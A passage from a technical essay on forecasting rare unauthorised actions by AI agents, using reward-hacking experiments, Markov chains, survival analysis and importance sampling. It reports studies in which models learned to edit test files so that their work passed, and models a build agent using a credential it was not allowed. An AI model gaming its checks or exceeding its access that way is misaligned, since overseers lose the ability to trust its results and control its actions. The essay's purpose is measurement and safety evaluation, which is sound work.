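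The proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to produce other policies. They also tested two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers, and found rewards consistent with light tails. When they searched for text that one model would overrate, using the best result 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A pass-or-fail score, like the build agent's, has no tail. The one-nat calculation still applies to it, because it assumes only that some rare behaviour scores better than the alternatives.

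The base policy may be a weak standard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a KL limit becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes measuring chi-squared divergence instead, over the states an agent visits rather than its actions. For a single behaviour this divergence is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), so a limit of 1 would hold the credential to about 1%. The two scales are not directly comparable, but chi-squared divergence penalises making a rare behaviour common far more heavily. Limiting changes in the visited states led to better true reward in every environment the paper tested.

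### How fast exploitation grows in training

These calculations give the rates that a limit allows, but training may not reach them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens in a task where they could identify every exploit. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a hidden check records whether the arithmetic is right.

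Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters directly on this reward, and only two learned to exploit it. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated unprompted, before training them on the reward. Qwen2.5-7B began reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero, but it started exploiting the test within 100 steps, and the rate peaked at 80–90%. In the final evaluation, it cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most probable token and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1.

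When the cheating solutions were removed before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and about 78% of its final answers were correct. A small difference in the starting policy, which a test of the fine-tuned model might easily have missed, therefore led to almost opposite results. But the cheating examples were not enough by themselves, since Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning and its cheating rate stayed near zero.

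Chance may explain part of such differences. Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that makes a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO can't reinforce an exploit that never occurs in those attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small models in a puzzle world where the right action, trying another tool after the usual one had failed, was rare. Most runs learned to do this for either all nine tested puzzle rules or none of them.

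The best predictor of whether training would teach the rare action was the number of groups expected to contain at least one success with it. About 10 such groups gave a one-in-ten chance of learning the action, 35 gave even odds and 80 gave nine in ten. When the action was too rare to learn, training removed between a quarter and a half of its remaining probability. If the same threshold applied to the build agent's credential, even odds would take about 44,000 groups of eight attempts. However, the threshold varied with the training settings, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

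Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of several exploits a model would adopt first. A language model judged the answers and sometimes accepted worthless ones, such as a single opening brace. For each exploit, the researchers multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The exploit with the highest product came first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation took hold. Ranking the exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone gave the right prediction in 6 of those runs, and ranking them by how often the starting policy produced them did so in 2.

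Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the fine-tuning data because they were otherwise too rare. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where an accepted cheat was often the only success in its group, so training reinforced it strongly. Neither this experiment nor the one in the puzzle world penalised divergence from the base policy, so the counts may differ when developers apply such a penalty.

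In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. Their simulator gives each problem probabilities of a correct answer, a cheat and any other outcome. It repeatedly draws a batch of attempts and updates the probabilities, so it is a Markov model of training. Cheating on one problem can make cheating on others more likely.

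The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used to predict how training would go for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight set-ups. Its predictions of the median time to the halfway point were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same set-up. The simulator needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector for the exploit, so it can forecast how a known kind of cheating will grow, but not whether a model will discover one that nobody has thought to look for.

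## From single steps to whole runs

A company that has trained a build agent will want to know how likely an unauthorised action is over a whole run, but its logs consist of single steps. A Markov chain can be used to calculate this probability from the single-step data. Suppose the agent is always in one of four states: working, blocked (for instance, because a repair needs a permission it lacks), done, or having just taken an unauthorised action. The company estimates the probability of each move from one state to the next from its logs.

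| From | To working | To blocked | To done | To unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Blocked | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |

A run ends when the agent is done or has taken an unauthorised action. Write w for the probability that a run now in the working state will eventually end in an unauthorised action, and b for the same probability from the blocked state. Each must equal the average of the probabilities one step later:

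w = 0.93w + 0.02b

b = 0.90w + 0.09b + 0.01

The first equation gives w = 2b/7. Substituting this into the second gives b = 1.53%, so w = 0.44%. On average, a run lasts about 20 steps but the agent is blocked for only 0.44 of a step, so a 1% risk at each blocked step gives a 0.44% risk per run.

Suppose the 0.01 comes from one unauthorised action in 100 blocked steps. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from 0.025% to 5.4%. If the chance of returning to work is still 0.90, the equations give a chance of an unauthorised action between about 0.01% and 2.2% per run. Over 1,000 runs, the company should expect between 0.1 and 22 unauthorised actions.

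The chain can't narrow this range because it adds no information about the rare step. The agent needs about 229 runs to produce 100 blocked steps, and one unauthorised action in 229 runs is also 0.44%. When a modeller fits a chain to complete runs by counting moves, the chain's probability for each ending always equals the share of runs that ended that way.

The chain is more useful for estimating probabilities that cannot be read directly from the logs. If the agent moves to a project where it gets blocked twice as often, the probability rises to 0.87% per run. The probability is 0.27% for the first 20 steps of a run and 1.53% for a run that is currently blocked.

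### Probabilistic model checking

Real chains can have thousands of states, and programs called probabilistic model checkers solve their equations. The user supplies a chain and a property, such as "the probability of ever reaching an unauthorised action is below 0.1%", written in a formal language. The program computes the probability and reports whether the property holds. The answer is exact for the chain, but it applies to the agent only to the extent that the chain describes the agent accurately.

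The property itself may be wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. On one benchmark they covered, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A property meant to guard against the gaps in a partly specified objective can therefore have the same gaps.

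In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied model checking to language models acting in small artificial environments with known transition probabilities. Their program describes the current state to the language model in words, interprets the answer as an action, and repeats this for every state the action could lead to. When there are no new states left, it passes the resulting chain to a model checker. The policy is memoryless because each description contains only the current state.

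In one environment, the agent must cross a 4 × 4 frozen lake with four holes, and it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the five small open models tested would have a 96% to 98% probability of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, would never fall in, but its chain contained only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. It would therefore never reach the goal either, a failure that checking only a safety property would miss.

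The build agent would be much harder to verify. Nobody has a complete list of transition probabilities for a company's servers, and the agent's prompt contains the history of the run. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that a model always gave the same answer to the same description. All the randomness in their chains comes from the environment, so their results do not measure how much the models' own choices vary.

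### Learning a chain from traces

When nobody can write the chain down, a modeller can estimate it from traces, which are step-by-step records of earlier runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this for household agents and self-driving cars. It uses a few yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and treats each combination of answers as a state. It then counts how often one state follows another.

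A simple count would give a probability of zero to any move missing from the traces. Wang and colleagues therefore add 1 to the count of every move that is possible in principle. If a state has n recorded departures and k possible successors, a move that occurred m times gets a probability of (m + 1)/(n + k).

This correction has a large effect on estimates for rare actions. In the build example, the blocked state has three possible successors, so one unauthorised action in 100 steps becomes 2/103, or 1.9%, and the probability per run rises from 0.44% to 0.85%. If the logs contained no unauthorised action, the added 1 alone would produce a rate of 1/103 and a probability per run of 0.43%.

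Wang and colleagues also guarantee that, with enough traces, the learned chain's probability of staying safe has a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the true value. They calculate that this takes between 185 and 1,016 traces for driving, where they use plain counts, and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks, where they add 1 to each count. Their experiments used 30 traces per scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to the chains they tested. An error of 0.1 would also be far too large for the build agent, since a true risk of 0.44% could appear as 10%. The guarantee also does not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

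Wang and colleagues tested the predictions by running a driving system in a simulator. The system combines neural networks with hand-written rules and has no language model. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted probability of staying safe fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.3, it warned before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios and raised no false alarms in the safe ones. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to act on, to 15.84 seconds. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lengthened the warnings to as much as 38.66 seconds but caused false alarms in every safe scenario.

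These results suggest that a chain learned from few traces can sometimes identify dangerous situations early. They don't show that violations follow 40% of the time when the chain predicts a 40% chance, and forecasting rare actions requires this accuracy. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring during a run the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

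### What a few states leave out

A four-state chain discards almost everything in the conversation. Suppose the build agent never uses the credential on its first blocked step, but has a one-in-nine chance of using it on each further step if it is still blocked. Nine in every 100 blocked steps are these further steps, so the average rate is still 1% and the chain still gives the correct answer of 0.44% per run.

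Suppose the company introduces a slower approval process, and the chance of staying blocked from one step to the next rises from 9% to 50%. The four-state chain predicts that 0.79% of runs will end in an unauthorised action. The true figure is 4.3%, because the agent now spends far more time in a situation that the chain averages together with others.

The company could correct this by splitting the blocked state into "just blocked" and "still blocked", but its logs would give little evidence for the split. Even if every blocked step carried the same risk, a single unauthorised action in 100 blocked steps would fall on one of the nine later steps 9% of the time. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) fit chains of this kind to agents' traces and accept the results only when checks support the choice of states and the Markov assumption. With so few unauthorised actions,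 a chain could easily pass such checks and still be badly wrong about them.

In theory, the agent's belief state is a much better summary of the history. It consists of the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible true states of its environment, given everything it has seen. Dixon restates a classic theorem that an optimal agent that can't observe the true state needs only its belief state. But a language model may not act optimally, and its behaviour can depend on details that an optimal agent would ignore. For example, a programmer's remark forty messages ago that the build must pass "whatever it takes" might make the agent more likely to use the credential, even though the remark contains no information about the server.

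Interval MDPs address another weakness, uncertainty in the transition probabilities. They replace each probability with a range, and a program finds the lowest and highest answers that those ranges allow. Suppose the chance of becoming blocked lies between 1% and 3%, and the chance of an unauthorised action from there between 0.025% and 5.4%. The probability per run then lies between 0.006% and 3.3%. If both ranges are 95% confidence intervals, the guarantee that both are correct is only at least 90%. Robust MDPs extend the idea to other sets of possible transition probabilities, and modellers usually use them to find the policy with the best worst case. The worst case can be too pessimistic, since it may combine extreme values that never occur together.

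Using ranges does not correct for a poorly chosen list of states. After the change in the approval process, the range for the unauthorised action would have an upper limit of 4.2% per run, slightly below the true 4.3%. The agent's actual rate on later blocked steps is 11%, outside a range estimated from the average of all blocked steps.

### A half-life for agents

The hazard of an event is the probability that it happens at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. In the four-state chain, the hazard of an unauthorised action is zero at the first step and 0.02% at the second, and it soon settles at about 0.023%. Under a chain with few states, a long run is therefore about as dangerous at step 190 as at step 20. Survival analysis, developed to study the time until events such as deaths or equipment failures, allows the hazard to rise or fall and is used to estimate how it changes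 over time.

Most of the data on agents' hazards concern failure at a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, records how long people need for each of its tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard of failure for each minute that a person would need. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

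S(t) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the hazard. The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

Under this model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's study at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considers this close enough to a third, given the noise in the data. The same formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

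Later analyses used a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Zhao reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (preprint, November 2026) that Fergus Hamilton estimated κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

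The difference is large at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of 8.7 minutes, while a κ of 0.6 implies one of 31 seconds.

### Why the horizon curve cannot settle the question

Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish that the hazard falls within a task, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half 1 per hour. The average success rate is then 64% on one-hour tasks, 25% on seven-hour tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks. If these rates are read as a single survival curve, 36% of runs appear to fail in the first hour but only 10% of the remaining runs in the eighth. The hazard appears to fall because successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind, even though it stays constant within each task.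 Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao's model gives each task a difficulty Z and a success probability of exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where k describes how the hazard changes within a task. Under this model, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 across all tasks is consistent with any k of 0.6 or more, including a constant or rising hazard within each task. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fitted κ was 0.53.

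Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these cases. If two runs of a task are independent, the probability that both succeed is

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

Two runs of a task both succeed with the same probability as one run of a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This remains true after averaging over difficulties, provided that longer tasks have the same distribution of Z. Under a constant hazard, k = 1 and the factor is 2. In the two-kind example, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 48% of the time, the same rate as a single run of a two-hour task.

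The table applies the formula to one of Zhao's examples, in which three kinds of hazard produce exactly the same horizon curve. The second and third columns are for tasks at the 50% horizon.

| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Both of two runs succeed | Equivalent task length for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 2 times |
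| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times |

The estimate of k is higher when runs of the same task agree more often. In METR's data, runs by the same model on the same task often agree. Zhao cites a separate analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Hägele and colleagues also compared repeated runs, but to measure how consistent a model's errors were.

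### Results on METR's data

Zhao analysed two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and estimated 1/k, which is above 1 when the hazard falls and below 1 when it rises. No model's 95% interval was entirely above 1, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls.

There is some evidence that it rises for the leading models. Zhao defined these as the models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, and compared only runs that started in different batches, since runs in the same batch might fail together from a shared technical fault. All five leading models in the first release had intervals entirely below 1. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Two GPT-5 runs both succeeded about as often as one run did on tasks 1.2 times as long. Under a constant hazard, those tasks would have to be twice as long.

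The second release gives weaker support. Only five of its ten leading models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five had intervals below 1. When Zhao compared all pairs of runs, nine of the ten models had intervals below 1. But none of the ten did when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed completing and left out those whose times METR had estimated. The two releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication.

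These estimates depend on several assumptions that the data can't verify:

- Separate runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Any shared cause that persists across batches would make the hazard look as if it rises.
- The distribution of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
- METR did not choose which tasks to repeat in a way that depended on difficulty and length together.
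- The horizon curve has the particular S-shape that METR fits to it.

Zhao also proves that the conclusion about direction holds without the Weibull form, though it still requires the other assumptions. Errors in the human times could bias the result the other way, making a rising hazard look flatter than it is.

Interpreting k as a change in risk during a run also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. METR's data cannot be used to test this assumption, because each task has only one length. Zhao points out that the same results would occur if a task's difficulty for an agent grew faster than the time a person needs for it, even if the risk did not increase during the run. Researchers would have to run shortened versions of the same tasks to separate the two explanations.

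Zhao, the preprint's only author, reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote and checked the code, and that Zhao personally checked the proofs and results. The argument that a horizon curve cannot show a falling hazard rests on established results in survival analysis and seems secure, but the finding of a rising hazard is much more tentative.

Whether the hazard rises or falls over time matters to a company choosing between letting one agent work for a long time and handing the task to a fresh one halfway. If the handover loses no progress and resets the hazard, it halves the accumulated hazard when k is 2, makes no difference when k is 1, and raises it by 41% when k is 0.5.

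### From failed tasks to harmful actions

METR's data are about failure to complete a task. Applying these conclusions to harmful actions is an inference that Zhao's paper doesn't test. An agent that becomes more likely to fail as it works might become more likely to use a credential because it keeps trying, or less likely because it gives up.

The warning about mixing does carry over mathematically. Suppose the credential is within reach in 10% of runs, and in those runs the agent has a constant 5% chance of using it at every step. Across all runs, the hazard starts at 0.5%. After 50 steps without an incident, it has dropped to 0.04%, because most of the runs with the credential within reach have already ended in an incident. That is the right forecast if the company knows nothing else about the run. But if it knows that the credential is within reach, the hazard at the next step is still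 5%, however long the agent has behaved well.

Unlike METR's data, logs of harmful actions record when each action occurred. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used similar timing data to study how long agents stick to a decision. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, a language model chose to keep waiting or to take the smaller reward, which ended the run. They recorded 84,540 runs by eight models and varied the persona in the prompt, whether agents saw each other's choices, and whether agents had to question themselves before acting.

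About one run in six ended early. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and, judging by the share of runs that lasted to the end, averaged about 0.7% per step afterwards. The models followed three different patterns. Some, such as GPT-4o-mini, had a low and nearly flat hazard. Others, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a hazard concentrated at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both an early and a late peak. A forecaster who applied the overall hazard curve to Llama 3.1 8B would have missed its late peak.

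Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a model that gives each step its own baseline hazard and lets each experimental condition multiply the odds:

log(h/(1 − h)) = (baseline for the step) + (effects of the conditions)

Giving the model a child persona in the prompt multiplied the odds of taking the reward by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. Seeing other agents' choices had almost no effect on the odds, and requiring the model to question itself raised them by 10%. If an agent with the adult persona had a 0.5% chance of taking the reward at each step (the hazard, h), it would take the reward in 9.5% of 20-step runs. The same agent with the child persona would do so in 57%.

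The rules allowed the agents to take the early reward, so the experiment measures how well they stuck to a course of action, not whether they would break a rule. The models were small or fairly old and had only two possible actions. Even so, one line of the prompt multiplied the odds more than eightfold, so a hazard, like an inferred goal, has to be estimated again when the instructions change.

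## Estimating how often a rare action occurs

Before it can use any of these models to forecast unauthorised actions, the company needs a rate for them, and its test runs may contain none. Suppose the build agent completes n independent runs without using the credential. If its true rate is p per run, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

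(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit is 0.3%, and at that rate a million runs after release would include 3,000 unauthorised actions. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company needs about three million clean runs. If the agent uses the credential once during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the company needs 4.7 million runs.

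The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the tests resemble the agent's later work. It also depends on exposure, the number of runs in which the action was possible. Suppose the action never occurred in 3,000 runs, and the agent could access a credential in 300 of them. The upper limit is then 0.1% for a run from the same mix of projects, but 1% for a run with an accessible credential. The 1% limit is the relevant one for a team whose configuration files all contain credentials.

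### How the prior changes the limit

To calculate the probability that the rate is low, which the 3/n limit does not give, the company needs a prior distribution over the rate. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). After n clean runs, b increases by n and a stays the same. The table shows what 1,000 clean runs imply under three priors.

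| Prior | Average rate before the test | Average rate after | 95% upper limit after | Probability that the next 1,000 runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, a common default (a = ½, b = ½) | 50% | 0.05% | 0.19% | 71% |
| Low rates expected (a = 1, b = 9,999) | 0.010% | 0.009% | 0.027% | 92% |

If an action never occurs during a test, a uniform prior on its rate gives only an even chance that it won't occur in an equally long period afterwards. A prior concentrated on low rates gives a much higher chance, but the test barely changes that prior, so almost all of the reassurance comes from whatever evidence justified the prior.

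The prior matters even more if the evaluator thinks the agent may never use the credential at all. Suppose she gives this a 50% probability and otherwise considers every rate equally likely. Then 1,000 clean runs raise that probability to 99.9%. If she instead thinks the only other possible rate is 1 in 10,000, they raise it only to 52%, because an agent with that rate would also have 1,000 clean runs 90% of the time.

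### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem with safety-critical software decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that people often required more reliability of such software than anyone could demonstrate. The paper grew out of discussions about requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the 3/n rule, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand. At about the same time, NASA engineers also found the necessary testing impractical, whether they treated the software as a black box or modelled part of its internal structure.

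In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the bound to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

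Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has since accumulated a large part of that mileage. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles and reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse than a benchmark for human drivers. By September 2025, Waymo was reporting 127 million miles. The human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation implies an average of only 1.4 deaths over that distance. This makes it too short to establish a lower death rate, but long enough to compare less severe crashes, which are much more common.

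An evaluator of the build agent could likewise count a more common event, such as the agent opening the file that contains the credential. To estimate the rate of the unauthorised action from that count, she would have to assume how often the more common event leads to the action.

### Sampling from a different model

Suppose the build agent's true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the company samples 500 runs. The relative standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimated rate divided by the true rate, is

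√((1 − p) / (n × p)) = √(0.9999 / 0.05) = 4.5

or about 450%. In 95% of such tests the action never occurs and the estimate is zero. In the others the estimate is at least 1 in 500, twenty times too high.

Measuring how often a rare action occurs takes many more runs than seeing it once. If the action occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, 30,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it, but reducing the relative standard error of the estimated rate to 10% takes a million. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the same point about language models reproducing passages of their training data almost word for word.

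Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing runs from a different model, the proposal, which takes the action more often, and then correcting for the difference. Write P(x) for the probability that the original model produces run x, Q(x) for the probability that the proposal does, and h(x) for 1 if the run contains the action and 0 if it does not. Then

p = Σ P(x) × h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

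The last expression averages over the proposal's runs, counting each run with the action as its weight, P(x)/Q(x), instead of 1. A run that the proposal produces a thousand times as often as the original model therefore counts as a thousandth. The estimate is correct on average, provided that every run with the action that is possible under the original model is also possible under the proposal.

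In the ideal case, the proposal raises the action's rate from 1 in 10,000 to 10%, and every run with the action has a weight of 1/1,000. A sample of 500 runs then contains about 50 with the action, and the relative standard error is √(0.9/50), or 13%. Plain sampling would need about 560,000 runs to be as accurate.

In practice the weights vary, and the proposal may make one form of the action more common but miss another. Suppose the build agent uses the credential to restore the old library in 2 of every 100,000 runs, and to switch off the failing test on the shared server in 8 of every 100,000. The proposal restores the library in 10% of runs but switches off the test no more often than before. In 96% of evaluations with 500 runs, the evaluator will see only restored libraries and estimate a rate of about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. She will calculate a relative standard error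 of about 13% from these runs, which gives her no sign that the estimate is wrong. In most of the remaining evaluations she will see one disabled test, which has a weight of 1, and her estimate will be about twenty times too high. The estimates average to the true rate over many evaluations, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

### Results on language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for five open language models. A request's elicitation probability is the probability that one sampled answer to it is harmful. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without adding any tricks to get around the models' training. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another model judge them.

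| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the most probable token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would therefore have missed most of the requests that can produce harmful answers. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. The larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

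For each model, the proposal was a modified version more prone to harmful answers. With 1,000 samples per request, importance sampling generally agreed with the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rarest.

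The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers, because the estimates were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18% for the true rate, and the researchers left out requests that had produced no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm with any practical amount of ordinary sampling.

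The judge's errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the measured rate will be about eleven times the true rate. More samples would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Even an accurate estimate may apply only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more dangerous. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimated probability for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst rewording. The researchers used extreme value theory to extend their estimates to requests they had not tested. They tested only single answers from models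 that do not reason at length before replying, and their method requires access to the model's weights.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, also uses a modified model but does not weight its outputs. At each token, it mixes the scores of the original model with those of a less safe version, giving the original a share of α. The evaluator measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. The method's developers observed that, below 50% compliance, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. The evaluator extends this line to α = 1, which is the original model alone, to forecast its compliance rate. For example, if the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the forecast for the original model is 0.1%.

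The developers tested this on Qwen3 4B, using requests with which the model had not complied in 100 attempts. Each method had to identify the requests with which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and did better than importance sampling. However, the test measured how well each method ranked the requests, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting the result. The comparison with importance sampling also used the less safe model as the proposal without adjustment, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs to reduce the error.

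The straight line is an empirical regularity and is not guaranteed to hold. If the logarithm fell twice as fast between 0.8 and 1 as it had before, the true rate in the example would be 0.01%, a tenth of the forecast. The method can also miss a form of the behaviour that the less safe model does not favour. In the build example, the line would follow the rate of restored libraries and give a forecast of about 2 in 100,000, however many runs the evaluator added. With importance sampling, the estimate would eventually be corrected as runs with disabled tests appeared.

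### Why long runs are harder

The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both models, so they cancel, leaving only the two policies. With π for the original policy and q for the proposal's,

weight = [π(a₀ | s₀) / q(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / q(a₁ | s₁)] × …

Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations with several turns, but did not test it.

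The error of the estimate depends on the second moment of the weights, which is the average of their squares. If each step multiplies the second moment by 1.1, 100 steps multiply it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A fairly small change to the agent is enough to produce a factor close to 1.1 per step. If the proposal raises the probability of one action from 1% to 10% at a step, the factor for that step is 0.01²/0.1 + 0.99²/0.9, or about 1.09.

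In the ideal case above, 500 samples gave a relative standard error of 13%. If the second moment grew by a factor of 14,000, the error would be about 1,700%, nearly four times that of plain sampling. If the proposal instead changed the agent's behaviour at only 10 of the 100 steps, the second moment would grow by a factor of 2.6 and the error would be 22%. Importance sampling can therefore work for long runs if the evaluator knows which few steps matter.

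A related method limits how far the proposal may raise the probability of any token. If the limit is a factor of 1.05, no outcome of a 100-token run can become more than 1.05¹⁰⁰, or 131, times as likely. An action that appears in 10% of the proposal's runs must then have a rate of at least 0.08% in the original model. Runs in which the action doesn't appear give no similar upper bound on its rate, since the proposal may not have made the action more likely.

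### Splitting a run into stages

Multilevel splitting avoids weights altogether. The evaluator divides the path to the rare action into stages. For the build agent these might be failing to repair the code, searching the configuration files, opening the one with the credential, and using it. She starts many runs and saves the state of each one that reaches the first stage. She then starts new runs from the saved states, keeps those that reach the next stage, and so on. The probability of the action is the product of the proportions that advance:

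p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose one run in ten advances at each of four stages, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator starts 125 runs per stage, the squared relative error is roughly 4 × 0.9/(125 × 0.1), or 0.29. The relative standard error is then about 54%, compared with 450% for plain sampling with the same total of 500 runs. In practice the staged estimate will have a larger error than this, because runs that start from the same saved state tend to resemble each other.

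Splitting requires no access to the model's weights or probabilities, so it suits agents that the company can only query. But the company has to save and restore everything that affects the run, including the agent's history and the state of any servers. The stages also have to cover the routes the agent can actually take to the action. If a programmer has pasted the credential into the conversation, the agent can use it without opening any file, and an evaluator who counts only runs that pass through all four stages will miss such runs.

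### Changing the environment instead of the agent

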